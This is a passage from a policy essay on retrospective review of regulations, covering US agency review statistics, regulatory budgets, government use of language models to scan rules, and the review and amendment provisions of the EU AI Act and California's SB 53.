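Small businesses can sue an agency that ignores section 610, but a speaker on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 215* said there had been almost no such lawsuits.

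Even when agencies carried out the reviews, small businesses didn't necessarily benefit. Michael See's *Willful Blindness* (2006) examined reviews from 1997 to 2005 and found that agencies seldom did more than publish a brief notice. When they did act, they were far more likely to increase the burden on small businesses than to reduce it. The article's critical tone is not surprising, since See had overseen compliance with the Act at the Small Business Administration and was working for an oil industry association when it appeared. A heavier burden can be the right outcome if the review finds that a safety rule was too weak.

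### Mandatory and discretionary reviews

The broadest study of this period is *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers nine agencies that issued almost 60% of all final federal rules from 2001 to 2006. The agencies reported more than 1,300 completed reviews. A statute or presidential order required some of these, but more often the agency itself decided to review a rule, for instance after an accident, the arrival of a new technology or a petition from a company.

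Mandatory reviews most often led to no change. One branch of the Department of Agriculture completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed no rules as a result. For nine of them, it explained that it had already modified the rules "numerous times" before the ten-year review was due. Counting only the changes that followed reviews would miss these earlier modifications.

Officials said that discretionary reviews led to changes more often than mandatory ones. At the Department of Labor's employee benefits office, nearly all of them did, because the office or the companies it regulates had already identified something to improve. GAO also looked at the changes to existing rules that agencies listed in December 2006. The EPA listed 64 and attributed 63 of them to its own discretion, although it had many mandatory reviews.

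These figures probably make discretionary reviews look more successful than they were. The EPA figure comes from tracing changes back to their causes, so it leaves out every discretionary review that changed nothing. Agencies also told GAO that they often did not report discretionary reviews that led to no change. Suppose an agency carries out 100 discretionary reviews and amends 40 rules. If it records only those 40 reviews, its recorded success rate will be 100%. If it also carries out 100 mandatory reviews, amends 10 rules and records every review, the gap in success rates will appear to be 90 percentage points when it is really 30. GAO acknowledged that it could not measure how often discretionary reviews led to changes.

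The 1,300 reviews also varied widely. One covered a single rule on rear-view mirrors, while another covered 131 regulations. Some involved little assessment. In one case, an agency decided that a rule needed no changes because it had received no comments, without assessing the other four factors in section 610.

A review by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration found that no company had ever been able to use the agency's 1988 standard for mechanical presses, because it required a validation that companies could not obtain. The agency then began looking for a way to revise the standard.

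The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was an exception to the pattern for mandatory reviews. A 1996 statute requires financial regulators to look every ten years for outdated or unduly burdensome requirements in statutes and in their own rules. The FDIC made at least four changes to its rules as a result. It and other regulators sent Congress more than 180 proposals for changing statutes, and Congress responded with an act that reduced burdens in nine areas. This is a useful precedent for AI safety regulation whose main duties are set by statute, because the financial regulators could not amend statutes themselves but could give Congress specific changes to vote on.

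### The Obama programme

In January 2011 Obama ordered agencies to submit plans within 120 days for reviewing significant rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". A second order, in July, encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to do the same. A third, in 2012, required progress reports every January and July and gave priority to reviews that would produce measurable savings or reduce paperwork.

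Agencies chose which rules to review based partly on public suggestions, but the public showed little interest. The plans of the main regulatory agencies drew only about 3,100 comments in total, while a single controversial rule can draw millions.

GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) followed 22 agencies through August 2013. They had planned 665 reviews and completed 246 of them, or 37%. The agencies amended the text of their regulations in 225 of the completed reviews, took other action, such as revising guidance, in 18, and decided that no action was necessary in only three. Aldy's figures for the programme, over a third of the planned reviews completed and more than 90% of those leading to amendments, come from this study.

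Progress varied a lot between agencies. The Department of Transportation completed 36 of its 98 planned reviews, while the Departments of Agriculture, Justice and Veterans Affairs completed none of their 32.

Many of the changes were modest but sensible. Customs officials could announce property seizures on a government website instead of in a local newspaper for three weeks in a row. The EPA exempted milk containers from a rule on spills because the Department of Agriculture already regulated them, and estimated that dairies would save about $150 million a year. Some changes were larger. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped several requirements for hospitals, including special training for non-physicians who give blood transfusions, and expected savings of more than $5 billion over five years.

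Raso (2017), writing for Brookings, compared the programme's output with all the rules that agencies issued. In the 30 months to August 2013, the same 22 agencies issued 7,644 final rules, of which Raso attributes 225 (2.9%) to the reviews. Over the whole programme, the White House budget office counted 800 completed reviews, while agencies issued 21,991 rules. If every review had produced a rule, the reviews would account for 3.6% of the total, but some produced none.

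The 2.9% figure is approximate because GAO counted reviews, not rules. The State Department, for example, completed 31 reviews but by Raso's count issued only 22 rules in the same period. At least nine of its reviews must therefore have produced no rule or shared a rule with another review.

The rules that came out of the reviews were more important than average. Raso examined the progress reports from July 2016, which listed 459 projects, most of them new since GAO's study. By April 2017 these projects had led to 238 final rules. Of these, 14% were "major", which usually means an expected effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year, compared with 2% of all rules issued from 2008 to 2015. Another 68% were "other significant", the next category down, compared with 12% of all rules. One earlier rule in this category let petrol stations stop capturing fuel vapour at the pump, because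 newer cars had equipment that captured it. The EPA expected the rule to save $87 million a year.

Agencies were still finishing reviews at a fairly steady pace in the sixth year of the Obama programme. The American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* describes the programme as a short burst of activity, and these later results also count against that description.

### Why the rates differ so much

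The Obama programme can look very successful or marginal, depending on the denominator. The table below combines the counts by GAO and Raso with one by Aldy, who examined 134 major rules listed in the budget office's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews that led to an amendment | 225 of 246 | 91% |
| Planned reviews that agencies completed by August 2013 | 246 of 665 | 37% |
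| Planned reviews that had led to an amendment by then | 225 of 665 | 34% |
| Major rules that came from the programme | 8 of 134 | 6% |
| All final rules that came from the programme | 225 of 7,644 | 3% |

These results are compatible because most completed reviews changed something, but agencies chose which rules to review and reviewed only a small fraction of them. The last two rows compare the reviews with newly issued rules, not with all the rules in force. Far more rules are in force than were issued in 30 months, so the share reviewed was probably even smaller than those rows suggest, although a single review can cover many rules. For example, the Federal Communications Commission, which is not among the 22 agencies, eliminated about 190 obsolete regulations through a few dozen reviews.

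The low share of all rules also makes the programme look worse than it was, because agencies issue thousands of routine rules, such as opening schedules for bridges, that don't each need a detailed study. Among major rules the programme's share was about twice as high, though still small at 6%.

The 91% is harder to interpret. Leaving a rule alone takes less time than amending it, because an amendment normally has to go through the full rulemaking procedure. If agencies had reviewed a random selection of rules with an open mind, many of the first reviews to finish should therefore have ended with no change. Only three of the 246 did, which suggests that many of the plans were lists of amendments that agencies already wanted to make.

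Under section 610, by contrast, a rule's date determines when its review is due, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that the Obama reviews were better studies than those under section 610. The same caution would apply to an AI law. If a state office reported that nine of its ten reviews had led to amendments, it would be worth asking whether any of the ten had dealt with the compute threshold or the definition of an incident.

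### What the counts leave out

Agencies would have made some of the changes without Obama's orders. In 44 of the 246 completed reviews, the agency was at least partly responding to a change in a statute. The EPA already had to review its air quality standards every five years, and the Department of Energy had to review its efficiency standards for household appliances every six. Both could report these reviews as part of the programme.

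Aldy tested how closely the programme was connected to the rules credited to it by examining the first five projects in each of eight agencies' 2012 progress reports. This gave 37 projects, because the Department of Justice listed only two. By September 2014, 25 of them had led to final rules, but only 14 of those rules mentioned retrospective review. Some of the other 11 may already have been in progress when the programme began, or the staff who wrote them may have had little contact with those who coordinated the reviews. Raso adds that a programme deserves some credit if it revives a stalled proposal, but the counts don't show which proposals were revived and which were already moving.

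An amendment can also make a rule stricter. Obama's order allowed agencies to expand rules as well as streamline or repeal them, and critics complained that many of the "reviews" simply imposed new requirements. The American Action Forum, in a critique Raso cites, put the added cost of the first round of reviews in 2016 at $16 billion. Raso's data don't show whether the critics were right, because they record how important a rule was but not whether it added or removed duties. GAO's categories are not much more help. Agencies said that 112 of the 246 reviews would make a rule more effective and 99 would reduce its burden, with some reviews in both groups, but a more effective rule could cost more or less to follow.

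The savings are uncertain too. Agencies reported savings of tens of billions of dollars in total, but these were mostly forecasts of what the amendments would save. Only 38 of the 246 completed reviews included a savings figure, and agencies measured savings over different periods and did not always explain their methods. GAO did not check whether the savings occurred. The scholar Cary Coglianese was very sceptical of the figure for the milk rule.

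Aldy found that the vast majority of the progress reports contained no evidence of a formal analysis of a rule's actual costs, benefits or effectiveness. Skipping that analysis is reasonable for a minor reporting requirement, because the study could cost more than it saved. But a "completed review" in these statistics was usually much less thorough than the studies described in the previous section. When EPA economists tried to establish the actual costs of five important rules, they found that public data were insufficient for four of them and had to consult industry experts.

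The programme did little to make future reviews easier. None of the major rules Aldy examined came with a plan for later evaluation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* also found no such plan in any of the rules it examined. The closest example Aldy describes is a 2013 rule on the speed of ships near endangered right whales, which committed the agency to reviewing costs and benefits within five years but gave little detail on how.

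### The European Union

The European Court of Auditors' counts of review and monitoring clauses, described earlier, show how often EU legislators asked for reviews and data, but not how often a review led to an amendment, so they can't confirm or contradict the American results.

The reviews also differ in who can act on them. Most of the American figures concern agencies that reviewed their own rules and could rewrite them. The European Commission evaluates statutes that normally only the Parliament and the Council can amend. The main duties in SB 53 and the EU AI Act are also set by statute, so the 91% from the Obama programme is probably far too high a forecast for reviews of AI safety laws.

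## Why many reviews left the rules as they were

In 2011 the EPA closed a section 610 review of its rule for plants that treat other companies' industrial waste. According to Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, the review lasted ten years and led to no changes, perhaps because the agency received no comments. The lack of comments doesn't show that the rule was good.

Researchers and former officials give several explanations for such results. Agencies have little reason to criticise their own rules and often lack the staff and data to study them. Firms may not want a rule reopened, and amending one is slow. Many reviewers ask only whether a rule is obsolete or too expensive.

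### Agencies judging their own rules

Officials who find fault with a rule may be criticising their own past decisions, and Wiener and Bennear think this awkwardness inhibits reviews. Lutter, who had professional experience of EPA rulemaking, says agencies tend to reward analysts whose work helps political leaders achieve their policy goals. Those leaders are in office for only a few years, and a study of an old rule seldom helps them change policy in that time.

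An agency can also make its own record look better through its choice of counterfactual. Congress ordered the EPA to study the Clean Air Act, and in 1997 the agency estimated that the law had cost $523 billion over twenty years and brought benefits of $6 trillion to $50 trillion. The mean estimate was $22 trillion, about the net worth of all US households. The EPA had compared the actual air with a scenario without the law, in which six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay. Lutter, who had co-written a critique of the study in 2000, adds that it didn't separate the law's effects from those of factory closures in the recession of the early 1980s. The law may still have been well worth its cost, since even a tenth of the mean benefit estimate would be about four times that cost.

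When Obama ordered agencies to review their rules, the EPA partly relabelled work it was doing anyway. In its August 2011 plan, the EPA promised savings of up to $1.5 billion over five years. The largest saving, almost $300 million, came from rethinking a proposal on lead paint rather than from reviewing an existing rule. The plan also included a possible rule that the EPA could issue only if Congress first passed a new law.

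The White House budget office supervised these plans, so central oversight did not prevent the relabelling. Virginia tried a stronger version, a state law that requires agencies to review every regulation every four years. Agencies often skipped the review or rubber-stamped the rule, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). Governor Glenn Youngkin created this office in 2022 and gave agencies a target for cutting requirements. The office was reporting on its own success, so it had an interest in making the earlier reviews look bad.

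California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem. One department recommends changes to the law's definitions, a different office receives the incident reports, and neither wrote the law.

### Too few staff

Reviews and new rules compete for the same analysts and money. Lutter notes that a retrospective study can cost more than a forecast because the data are complicated, and that a forecast is more useful to officials with a decision to make. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Bull writes from experience as director of Virginia's office that agencies naturally move on to the next problem once they have dealt with one.

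The 90-day moratorium of 1992 freed some staff, but it was too short for thorough reviews. A permanent team has done better at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, which has an evaluation division in its statistics centre. Lutter counted 92 evaluations since 1973 of the costs or effectiveness of NHTSA's rules and programmes.

An AI regulator is likely to be even shorter of experts. Suppose it has eight people who can judge whether a developer tested a model properly. A year-long review that needs two of them would occupy a quarter of these experts, and a serious incident would probably pull them off the review. A legislature can pay for a separate review team, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool as the developers.

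### Data that nobody collected

Lutter searched for retrospective studies of federal rules that estimated both the costs and a reasonable measure of the benefits, such as injuries avoided, and found them for only five rules, all of them NHTSA's. This finding also weakens the budget office's and Harrington's comparisons of benefits and costs described earlier, because many of the underlying studies did not estimate benefits. Studies of pesticide bans, for instance, reported the cost per acre, which does not measure improvements in health. Fraas (2025), in *Administrative Initiatives to Advance Retrospective Analysis*, writes that agencies still rarely carry out robust retrospective analyses.

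NHTSA has the advantage that old and new cars share the same roads. In 1983 it issued a rule requiring a third brake light, mounted high on the back of the car. Its evaluators later used police crash reports to compare cars from model years 1986–89, which all had the light, with cars from 1982–85, which mostly did not. For each group, in each state and year, they divided rear impacts by other impacts and adjusted for the age of the cars. Other impacts served as a control because a brake light shouldn't affect them.

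The light reduced injuries and damage by less than 5%. NHTSA had expected 33%, based on trials that assigned the lights to vehicles at random. Drivers may have stopped noticing the light once most cars had one. The lights also cost more than forecast, but their benefits still far exceeded their costs. NHTSA published these results even though they contradicted its forecasts.

NHTSA also doesn't have to rely on manufacturers for cost figures, which they could exaggerate if surveyed. Its contractors take sample vehicles apart, weigh the components and estimate what each part costs to make.

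The EPA has a harder job. To estimate how a rule affected people's health, its analysts have to work out how far the rule reduced emissions, model the change in air quality, and use medical studies to estimate how many illnesses this prevented. Every step adds uncertainty. Lutter considers randomly assigning factories to real pollution controls or ineffective "placebo" ones, but points out that this would leave some communities less protected and that factories would lobby for the placebo. He suggests prizes for researchers who find acceptable ways to build data collection into environmental rules.

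A simpler remedy is to plan the measurements while writing the rule, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* (2016) recommends. The Obama administration also favoured this, but hardly any agency did it.

AI developers hold most of the data on testing and incidents, but a regulator could examine the product itself, as NHTSA does. If it ran the same safety tests on every released model and kept access to older ones, its record would not depend on what developers chose to report. The regulator would still need a counterfactual, because models released before and after a law differ in many other ways. It would also learn nothing about models that developers use only internally, unless the law gave it access.

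### Firms that have already paid

A company that has spent money to comply with a rule may not want it repealed. Suppose a rule requires each firm to buy a $5 million testing system that costs $200,000 a year to run. Repeal would save an established firm $200,000 a year, but it would also let new competitors enter without spending the $5 million. The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that retrospective review has no constituency, since agencies and established businesses both have reasons to leave old rules alone.

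There is some evidence against this argument about incentives. The Bush administration received nearly 400 suggestions for reforming rules in its two calls to the public, so some people do want changes. But the weak public response to Obama's plans fits the argument.

Virginia looked for bad rules without waiting for complaints, by comparing its rules with those of other states. Bull suggests that if Wyoming required half as many hours of training for a profession and had no worse results, Virginia should consider whether its own requirement was too high.

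Large AI developers may resemble the established firm, since they already publish safety frameworks. OpenAI even asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it may have had other reasons. A reviewer who consulted only companies covered by the law could misjudge its burden. It would be better to also consult developers just below the thresholds and investors who decided against funding a new developer.

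### Amending a rule takes longer than keeping it

Virginia's current review procedure comes from *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), an executive order by Governor Abigail Spanberger, Youngkin's successor. Every four years, an agency that wants to keep a rule must announce a review, take comments for at least 21 days and publish its findings within another 120 days.

To amend the rule by the standard route, the agency has to submit a notice of intent, then a proposal, then a final text. The budget department and a cabinet secretary check each of these, and their deadlines add up to 122 days. The agency also has up to 180 days after each of the first two comment periods to file the next document. Together, these steps can take up to 482 days, or about 16 months, not counting the comment periods. The attorney general and the governor's office add further time, for which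 the order sets no deadline.

An official with other work to do may reasonably decide that a slightly flawed rule isn't worth the effort of changing. Virginia has a fast track for changes that officials expect to be uncontroversial, with deadlines that add up to 54 days. This is useful for removing an outdated form, but a change to an AI law's compute threshold would almost certainly be too controversial to qualify.

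### What reviewers are told to look for

Wiener and Bennear note that governments have made impact assessments routine over several decades, but retrospective review has made much less progress, despite the presidential orders. They argue that this is partly because the US government nearly always asks the agency that issued a rule to review that one rule, and to consider mainly whether it is obsolete and how to make it cheaper.

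Reviewing each rule separately can reduce the burden of a single rule, but it can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose five states each require an annual safety report that takes a small developer's only safety engineer three weeks. Together the reports would take up 15 weeks of the engineer's year, but each state's reviewer would count only three and find the burden modest.

Benefits can be just as hard to assign to one rule. Harrington doubted that anyone could work out how much each fuel or vehicle rule had reduced emissions, because the EPA had issued several rules against the same pollutants in the same period.

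Reviews that focus on cost also tend to overlook harmful and beneficial side effects. Because each agency studies only its own rules, nobody learns which forecasting methods are accurate or which kinds of rule work best across fields.

Statutes can narrow reviews further. The EPA must review each drinking-water standard at least every six years, but any revision has to keep or increase the protection of health. A study showing that a standard was too strict would therefore be useless to the agency, and Lutter thinks this may discourage such studies. However, legal limits don't fully explain the lack of careful retrospective studies, because the EPA had no established practice of doing them for pesticides either, even though the law lets it weigh costs and benefits there.

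Wiener and Bennear recommend choosing the reviewer to suit the goal. The issuing agency usually has the most data and expertise on its rule, and the legal power to change it, so it is well placed to reduce that rule's cost. Learning about several rules at once requires a body that can review rules across agencies. The Mercatus Center's *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy* similarly proposes studying whole regulatory programmes, and suggests that Congress could create a nonpartisan office to analyse rules before and after they take effect.

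### Comparing reviewers

| Reviewer | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agency | Data, expertise, power to amend its own rules | Judges its own work |
| Evaluation team within the agency, as at NHTSA | Data, expertise, experience from earlier studies | Competes with new rules for money |
| Central office, as in Virginia | Backing of the governor | Depends on agencies for expertise, and a new governor can abolish it |
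| Audit body, such as GAO | Independence, access to many agencies | Has usually checked reviews rather than measured the effects of rules, and cannot amend them |
| Outside academics | Independence, good methods | Little access to confidential data, no power to amend |

NHTSA has the best record of reviewing its own rules, but it is unclear how much its evaluations have changed them. Analysts at the agency and at the White House budget office told Lutter that the effect was hard to identify because NHTSA also relies on new crash tests and engineering studies. Its record shows that an agency can produce good evidence about its own rules, but not that the evidence leads to amendments.

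Academics have produced some of the most critical findings. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied a large sample of sites in Superfund, the US programme to clean up toxic waste, and found a median cost of $5 billion for each case of cancer avoided. The clean-ups may have had other benefits, such as better water. But Lutter points out that the study did not identify which EPA regulations were responsible, so an official who accepted its findings still wouldn't know which text to change. Reviewing a whole programme can reveal a problem that reviews of individual rules miss, but someone must then trace the problem to a particular rule.

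An independent commission to review AI rules would be hard to staff. It would need people who understand how developers train and test models, and many of them work for the developers. People who have worked at a developer are also the most likely to know which records to ask for. But some would probably expect to return to a developer, which would give them a reason to go easy on a future employer. A law barring them from working for a developer for two years after they leave the commission would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also discourage good applicants.

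Academics could avoid some of these conflicts, but they can't see SB 53's confidential incident reports. As a compromise, academics could design a study and publish the method in advance, and state officials with access to the reports could carry it out. The officials would then have less freedom to choose a flattering comparison, which Lutter believes the EPA did.

### Regulatory budgets

A regulatory budget is meant to give agencies a reason to review old rules by making that review a condition for issuing new ones. Donald Trump's 2017 order required agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal for each new one, and his 2025 order raised the number to ten.

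Bull describes the 2017 order as a forcing mechanism but notes that agencies still chose which rules to give up. An agency with that choice may pick the rules that are easiest to repeal, or that nobody follows any more, rather than the most harmful ones.

In July 2026 the administration published a plan aimed at 702 rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). Its projected savings were $1.5 trillion, compared with $211.8 billion the year before. That forecast averages about $2.1 billion per rule, so a few very expensive rules may account for much of it.

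Virginia's target worked in a similar way. Agencies had to cut 25% of the requirements in their regulations, where a requirement was anything a person "must", "shall" or must not do. By January 2026 they had removed or eased 119,784 of 335,511, or 35.7%. The office estimates that this saves Virginians more than $1.4 billion a year. A count of requirements is more informative than a count of pages, but it still exaggerates how much changed:

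- Two agencies, for housing and transport, account for 77% of the total reduction.
- Agencies removed more than 57,000 requirements from outside documents that their rules incorporated. In many cases they were no longer enforcing those documents.
- The housing department judged that 98.5% of its requirements were critical to health, safety and welfare. The office gave it credit for making houses cheaper to build instead. It estimated a saving of $24,102 per house, which was 25.7% of the estimated $93,870 that regulation adds to the price.

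The housing figure compares Virginia's building code with the national model code, so it may include savings from changes that Virginia made before the programme started.

The main objection to regulatory budgets is that they count costs and neglect benefits. NHTSA's brake light would have looked ideal for repeal, since it cost more than forecast and was much less effective, but repealing it would have made the public worse off. Virginia partly answered the objection by requiring a cost-benefit analysis for every change to a rule. Yet its progress towards the target depended on removing or easing requirements. When the state cut training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, for example, the office reported savings of $2.7 million a year but gave no figure for any effect on safety or quality.

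A budget that counts only the costs of rules would be especially biased against AI safety rules. A developer can add up the hours its staff spend on incident reports, but the main benefit of reporting is a lower chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure from a few years without one. Under such a budget, the reporting duty would look like pure waste.

### Using language models to review rules

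Since 2025, governments have also used language models to read their regulations. This addresses the shortage of staff, because a model can read in hours what would take officials months.

Virginia launched its programme in July 2025 (Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51*, 2025). Bull explains that the system compared each rule with its authorising statute and separated requirements the agency could drop from those required by the statute. It also looked for overlaps, wordy passages, rules stricter than those in other states, and rules with high costs and low benefits. A preliminary cost-benefit analysis took about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one, with a web search for studies, took 15 to 20 minutes. If the system found no source for a figure, it guessed and labelled the figure as a guess.

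The office published no error rate, but its final report acknowledges that the system tended to produce false positives. This happened because Virginia's rules often don't cite all the statutes behind them, so the system had to search all of state and federal law.

The system's effect on the rules is also unclear. Virginia had reached its 25% target before it launched the programme. The Royal Examiner reported that agencies had cut or eased nearly 89,000 requirements by then. Agencies cut or eased about 31,000 more over the next six months, but the office did not say how many of these changes came from the system's suggestions. The system typically recommended cutting 10% to 50% of the text of guidance documents, which explain the rules. But almost all of the reduction the office reported came from deleting whole documents, and many agencies ran out of time to shorten the rest.

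In June 2026 Spanberger revoked Youngkin's orders, along with all guidance on the AI programme. The new order keeps the four-yearly reviews but does not require agencies to use AI for them. It does not restore any of the deleted requirements.

The federal effort was more ambitious. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up by the Trump administration to shrink the government, planned to use an AI tool to analyse about 200,000 federal rules and expected to mark about 100,000 for deletion. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which relays Washington Post reporting, also reports that the tool had already helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee said it had made several errors. Even a 5% error rate, a figure chosen only for illustration, would mean 10,000 mistakes across 200,000 rules.

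Staff at the housing department were supposed to make the final decision, but the process favoured deletion. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes instructions that treated "proposed regulatory eliminations" as "the default case". Employees who disagreed had to explain why in a spreadsheet, so a proposed deletion would stand if they did nothing. The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), said the tool focused on deletions and that major revisions and additions belonged in other documents. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop it was unclear whether the department had written or rescinded any rule because of the tool.

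San Francisco used AI for a much narrower task. Stanford RegLab (2025) built a system called STARA that searched the city's laws for every requirement to produce a report. The laws ran to nearly 16 million words, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025). Apolitical reports that STARA found 528 such requirements, 488 of which the city could change by ordinance. City lawyers checked every result by hand and asked each department which reports it still needed. They then proposed to delete or merge 174 of the requirements.

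An AI system can find a reporting duty, but deciding whether the report is still worth having is partly a political question, and the politics took longer. The city attorney introduced the ordinance in June 2025, and the Board of Supervisors passed it by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026. The local news site Mission Local (2026) reported that one supervisor, Myrna Melgar, agreed with most of the changes but asked whether the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. It also reported that others objected to changing reports on surveillance and to putting 362 pages of amendments to a single vote.

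STARA did better than human researchers and general-purpose AI tools in RegLab's own tests. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested leading general models on a Labor Department survey of state laws and found them useful for preliminary research, but far less accurate than promised when they did the whole task. Models have improved greatly since then, so current error rates are probably lower.

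Even with better models, a court could still throw out a repeal. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that critics worry AI will make such decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

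Even a perfect reader could not learn a rule's effects from its text. A model can find contradictions, dead references and duties that two agencies both impose. It can also summarise every published study of a rule, but most rules have no published studies. Without them, its 20-second cost-benefit analysis is a forecast, much like the impact assessment the agency could have made before the rule took effect. Reading in 1983 could not have shown how far NHTSA had overestimated the third brake light's effect, because measuring that effect took years of crash reports.

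Language models could be much more useful where records already exist. They could sort thousands of incident descriptions or track how the commitments in safety frameworks change from year to year. But they can't recover figures that developers never recorded.

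## The power to amend: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

If a review in 2027 concluded that a compute threshold was out of date, the European Commission could change the number itself unless the Parliament or the Council objected. In California, the department that reviews the threshold could only write to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change it.

### What the AI Act's review clause requires

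The legal scholar Smuha describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation. Article 5 bans a few practices. Some other systems count as "high-risk", and companies may sell them only if they meet certain requirements. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already have their own EU safety laws, which Annex I lists. The rest have uses that Annex III lists under eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

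The Act's review clause, *Article 112* (European Commission online copy), requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the uses in Annex III or the list of bans, and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas.

The 2028 report must also cover how the Act is supervised, including the staff and funding of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, and the number of companies that have entered the market since the Act began to apply. The count of new companies is useful, but it will not show how many would have entered without the Act.

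Article 112 also requires a review of the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. An assessment of the Act's enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", taking into account new technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights.

The compute threshold for general-purpose models is probably the number in the Act that will go out of date fastest, but the yearly and 2028 reviews don't have to cover it. The first scheduled review that must cover it is in 2029, although the Commission can choose to review it earlier.

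### What the Commission can change without a new law

The Commission uses its delegated power by adopting a "delegated act", a binding text that supplements or amends a statute. The EU treaties allow this only for "non-essential elements", so legislators must make the main policy choices themselves. The table shows how the AI Act divides the work.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
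| High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Commission |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and Council |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | Commission |
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council |
| Definition of an AI system | Parliament and Council |
| Dates on which duties begin | Parliament and Council |

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing for those risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51(3), the Commission adjusts the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can also impose the same duties on the developer of an individual model below the threshold. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 operations may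 therefore still have these duties, whereas SB 53 does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

Article 97, as currently worded, limits the Commission's power in several ways. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. Either can also revoke the power at any time. The main delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the power continues if nobody acts.

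Article 112 requires the yearly assessments only until this delegation ends. If the Parliament distrusted how the Commission had used its power and let that power expire in 2029, the Commission would also no longer have to check the lists every year.

### Schrepel's comparison of eight laws

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, compared the AI Act with seven other EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, on subjects ranging from online platforms to computer chips. He checked each law against fourteen criteria, in four groups:

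- **Monitoring:** whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether companies supply data in real time, and whether computers can process it.
- **Triggers:** whether the law defines indicators for a change, sets a timetable for reviews, and makes them mandatory.
- **Amendment:** which procedure applies, what the Commission can change by itself, how much of the law is open to change, and whether the rules can become both stricter and looser.
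- **Learning:** whether some body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, whether outsiders have a say, and whether a change needs an impact assessment.

The laws did best on monitoring and timetables. About three quarters require some collection of data on their effects, according to *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), a shorter essay on the same research. Nearly all schedule reviews, usually every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires anything close to real-time data. Six of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission decide whether to act on a review. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

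The AI Act did better than most of the others. It has a yearly assessment, some indicators of how well it is working, and an advisory board of member states that can recommend changes to the bans and to Annex III. But Schrepel notes that the board can't start the process itself, so a national authority that finds a new kind of harm has to persuade the Commission to start it.

In the shorter essay, Schrepel also complains that Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses to Annex III but not remove them. This is wrong. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The Commission reads the Act the same way, describing its power in the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) as one of "adding, modifying or deleting" uses.

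The complaint is still partly right, because removing a use is harder than adding one. To add a use, the Commission has to show that it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already on the list. To remove one, it has to show that doing so would not leave people less protected. Even if the risk from software that screens job applications had fallen a long way, the high-risk duties would probably still protect a few applicants, so the Commission might have to show that some other law protected them just as well.

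Schrepel also contrasts "may" with "shall" and argues that Article 112(10) only permits the Commission to propose amendments. The text reads "shall, if necessary", which imposes a duty. But the Commission judges what is necessary, so Schrepel's conclusion that the decision is largely political still holds despite this misreading.

A more general weakness of the study is that it scores only the text of the laws, so a timetable gets the same score whether or not anyone keeps to it. The AI Act's yearly assessment was soon late.

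### The first yearly assessment

The first assessment was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported that the Commission had postponed it to the autumn because the rules on general-purpose models were more urgent. By March 2026 the Commission was promising it for April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Commission sent the report to the Council on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. The same competition for staff that hampered American reviews delayed this one, even though the Commission has far more money than a state agency.

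For its report, the European Commission consulted member states, most of which saw no need for changes yet, and ran a public consultation that received 547 responses. It also reviewed 3,791 incidents from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development database that collects reports of AI harm, mostly from the media. The incidents covered January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the report came out.

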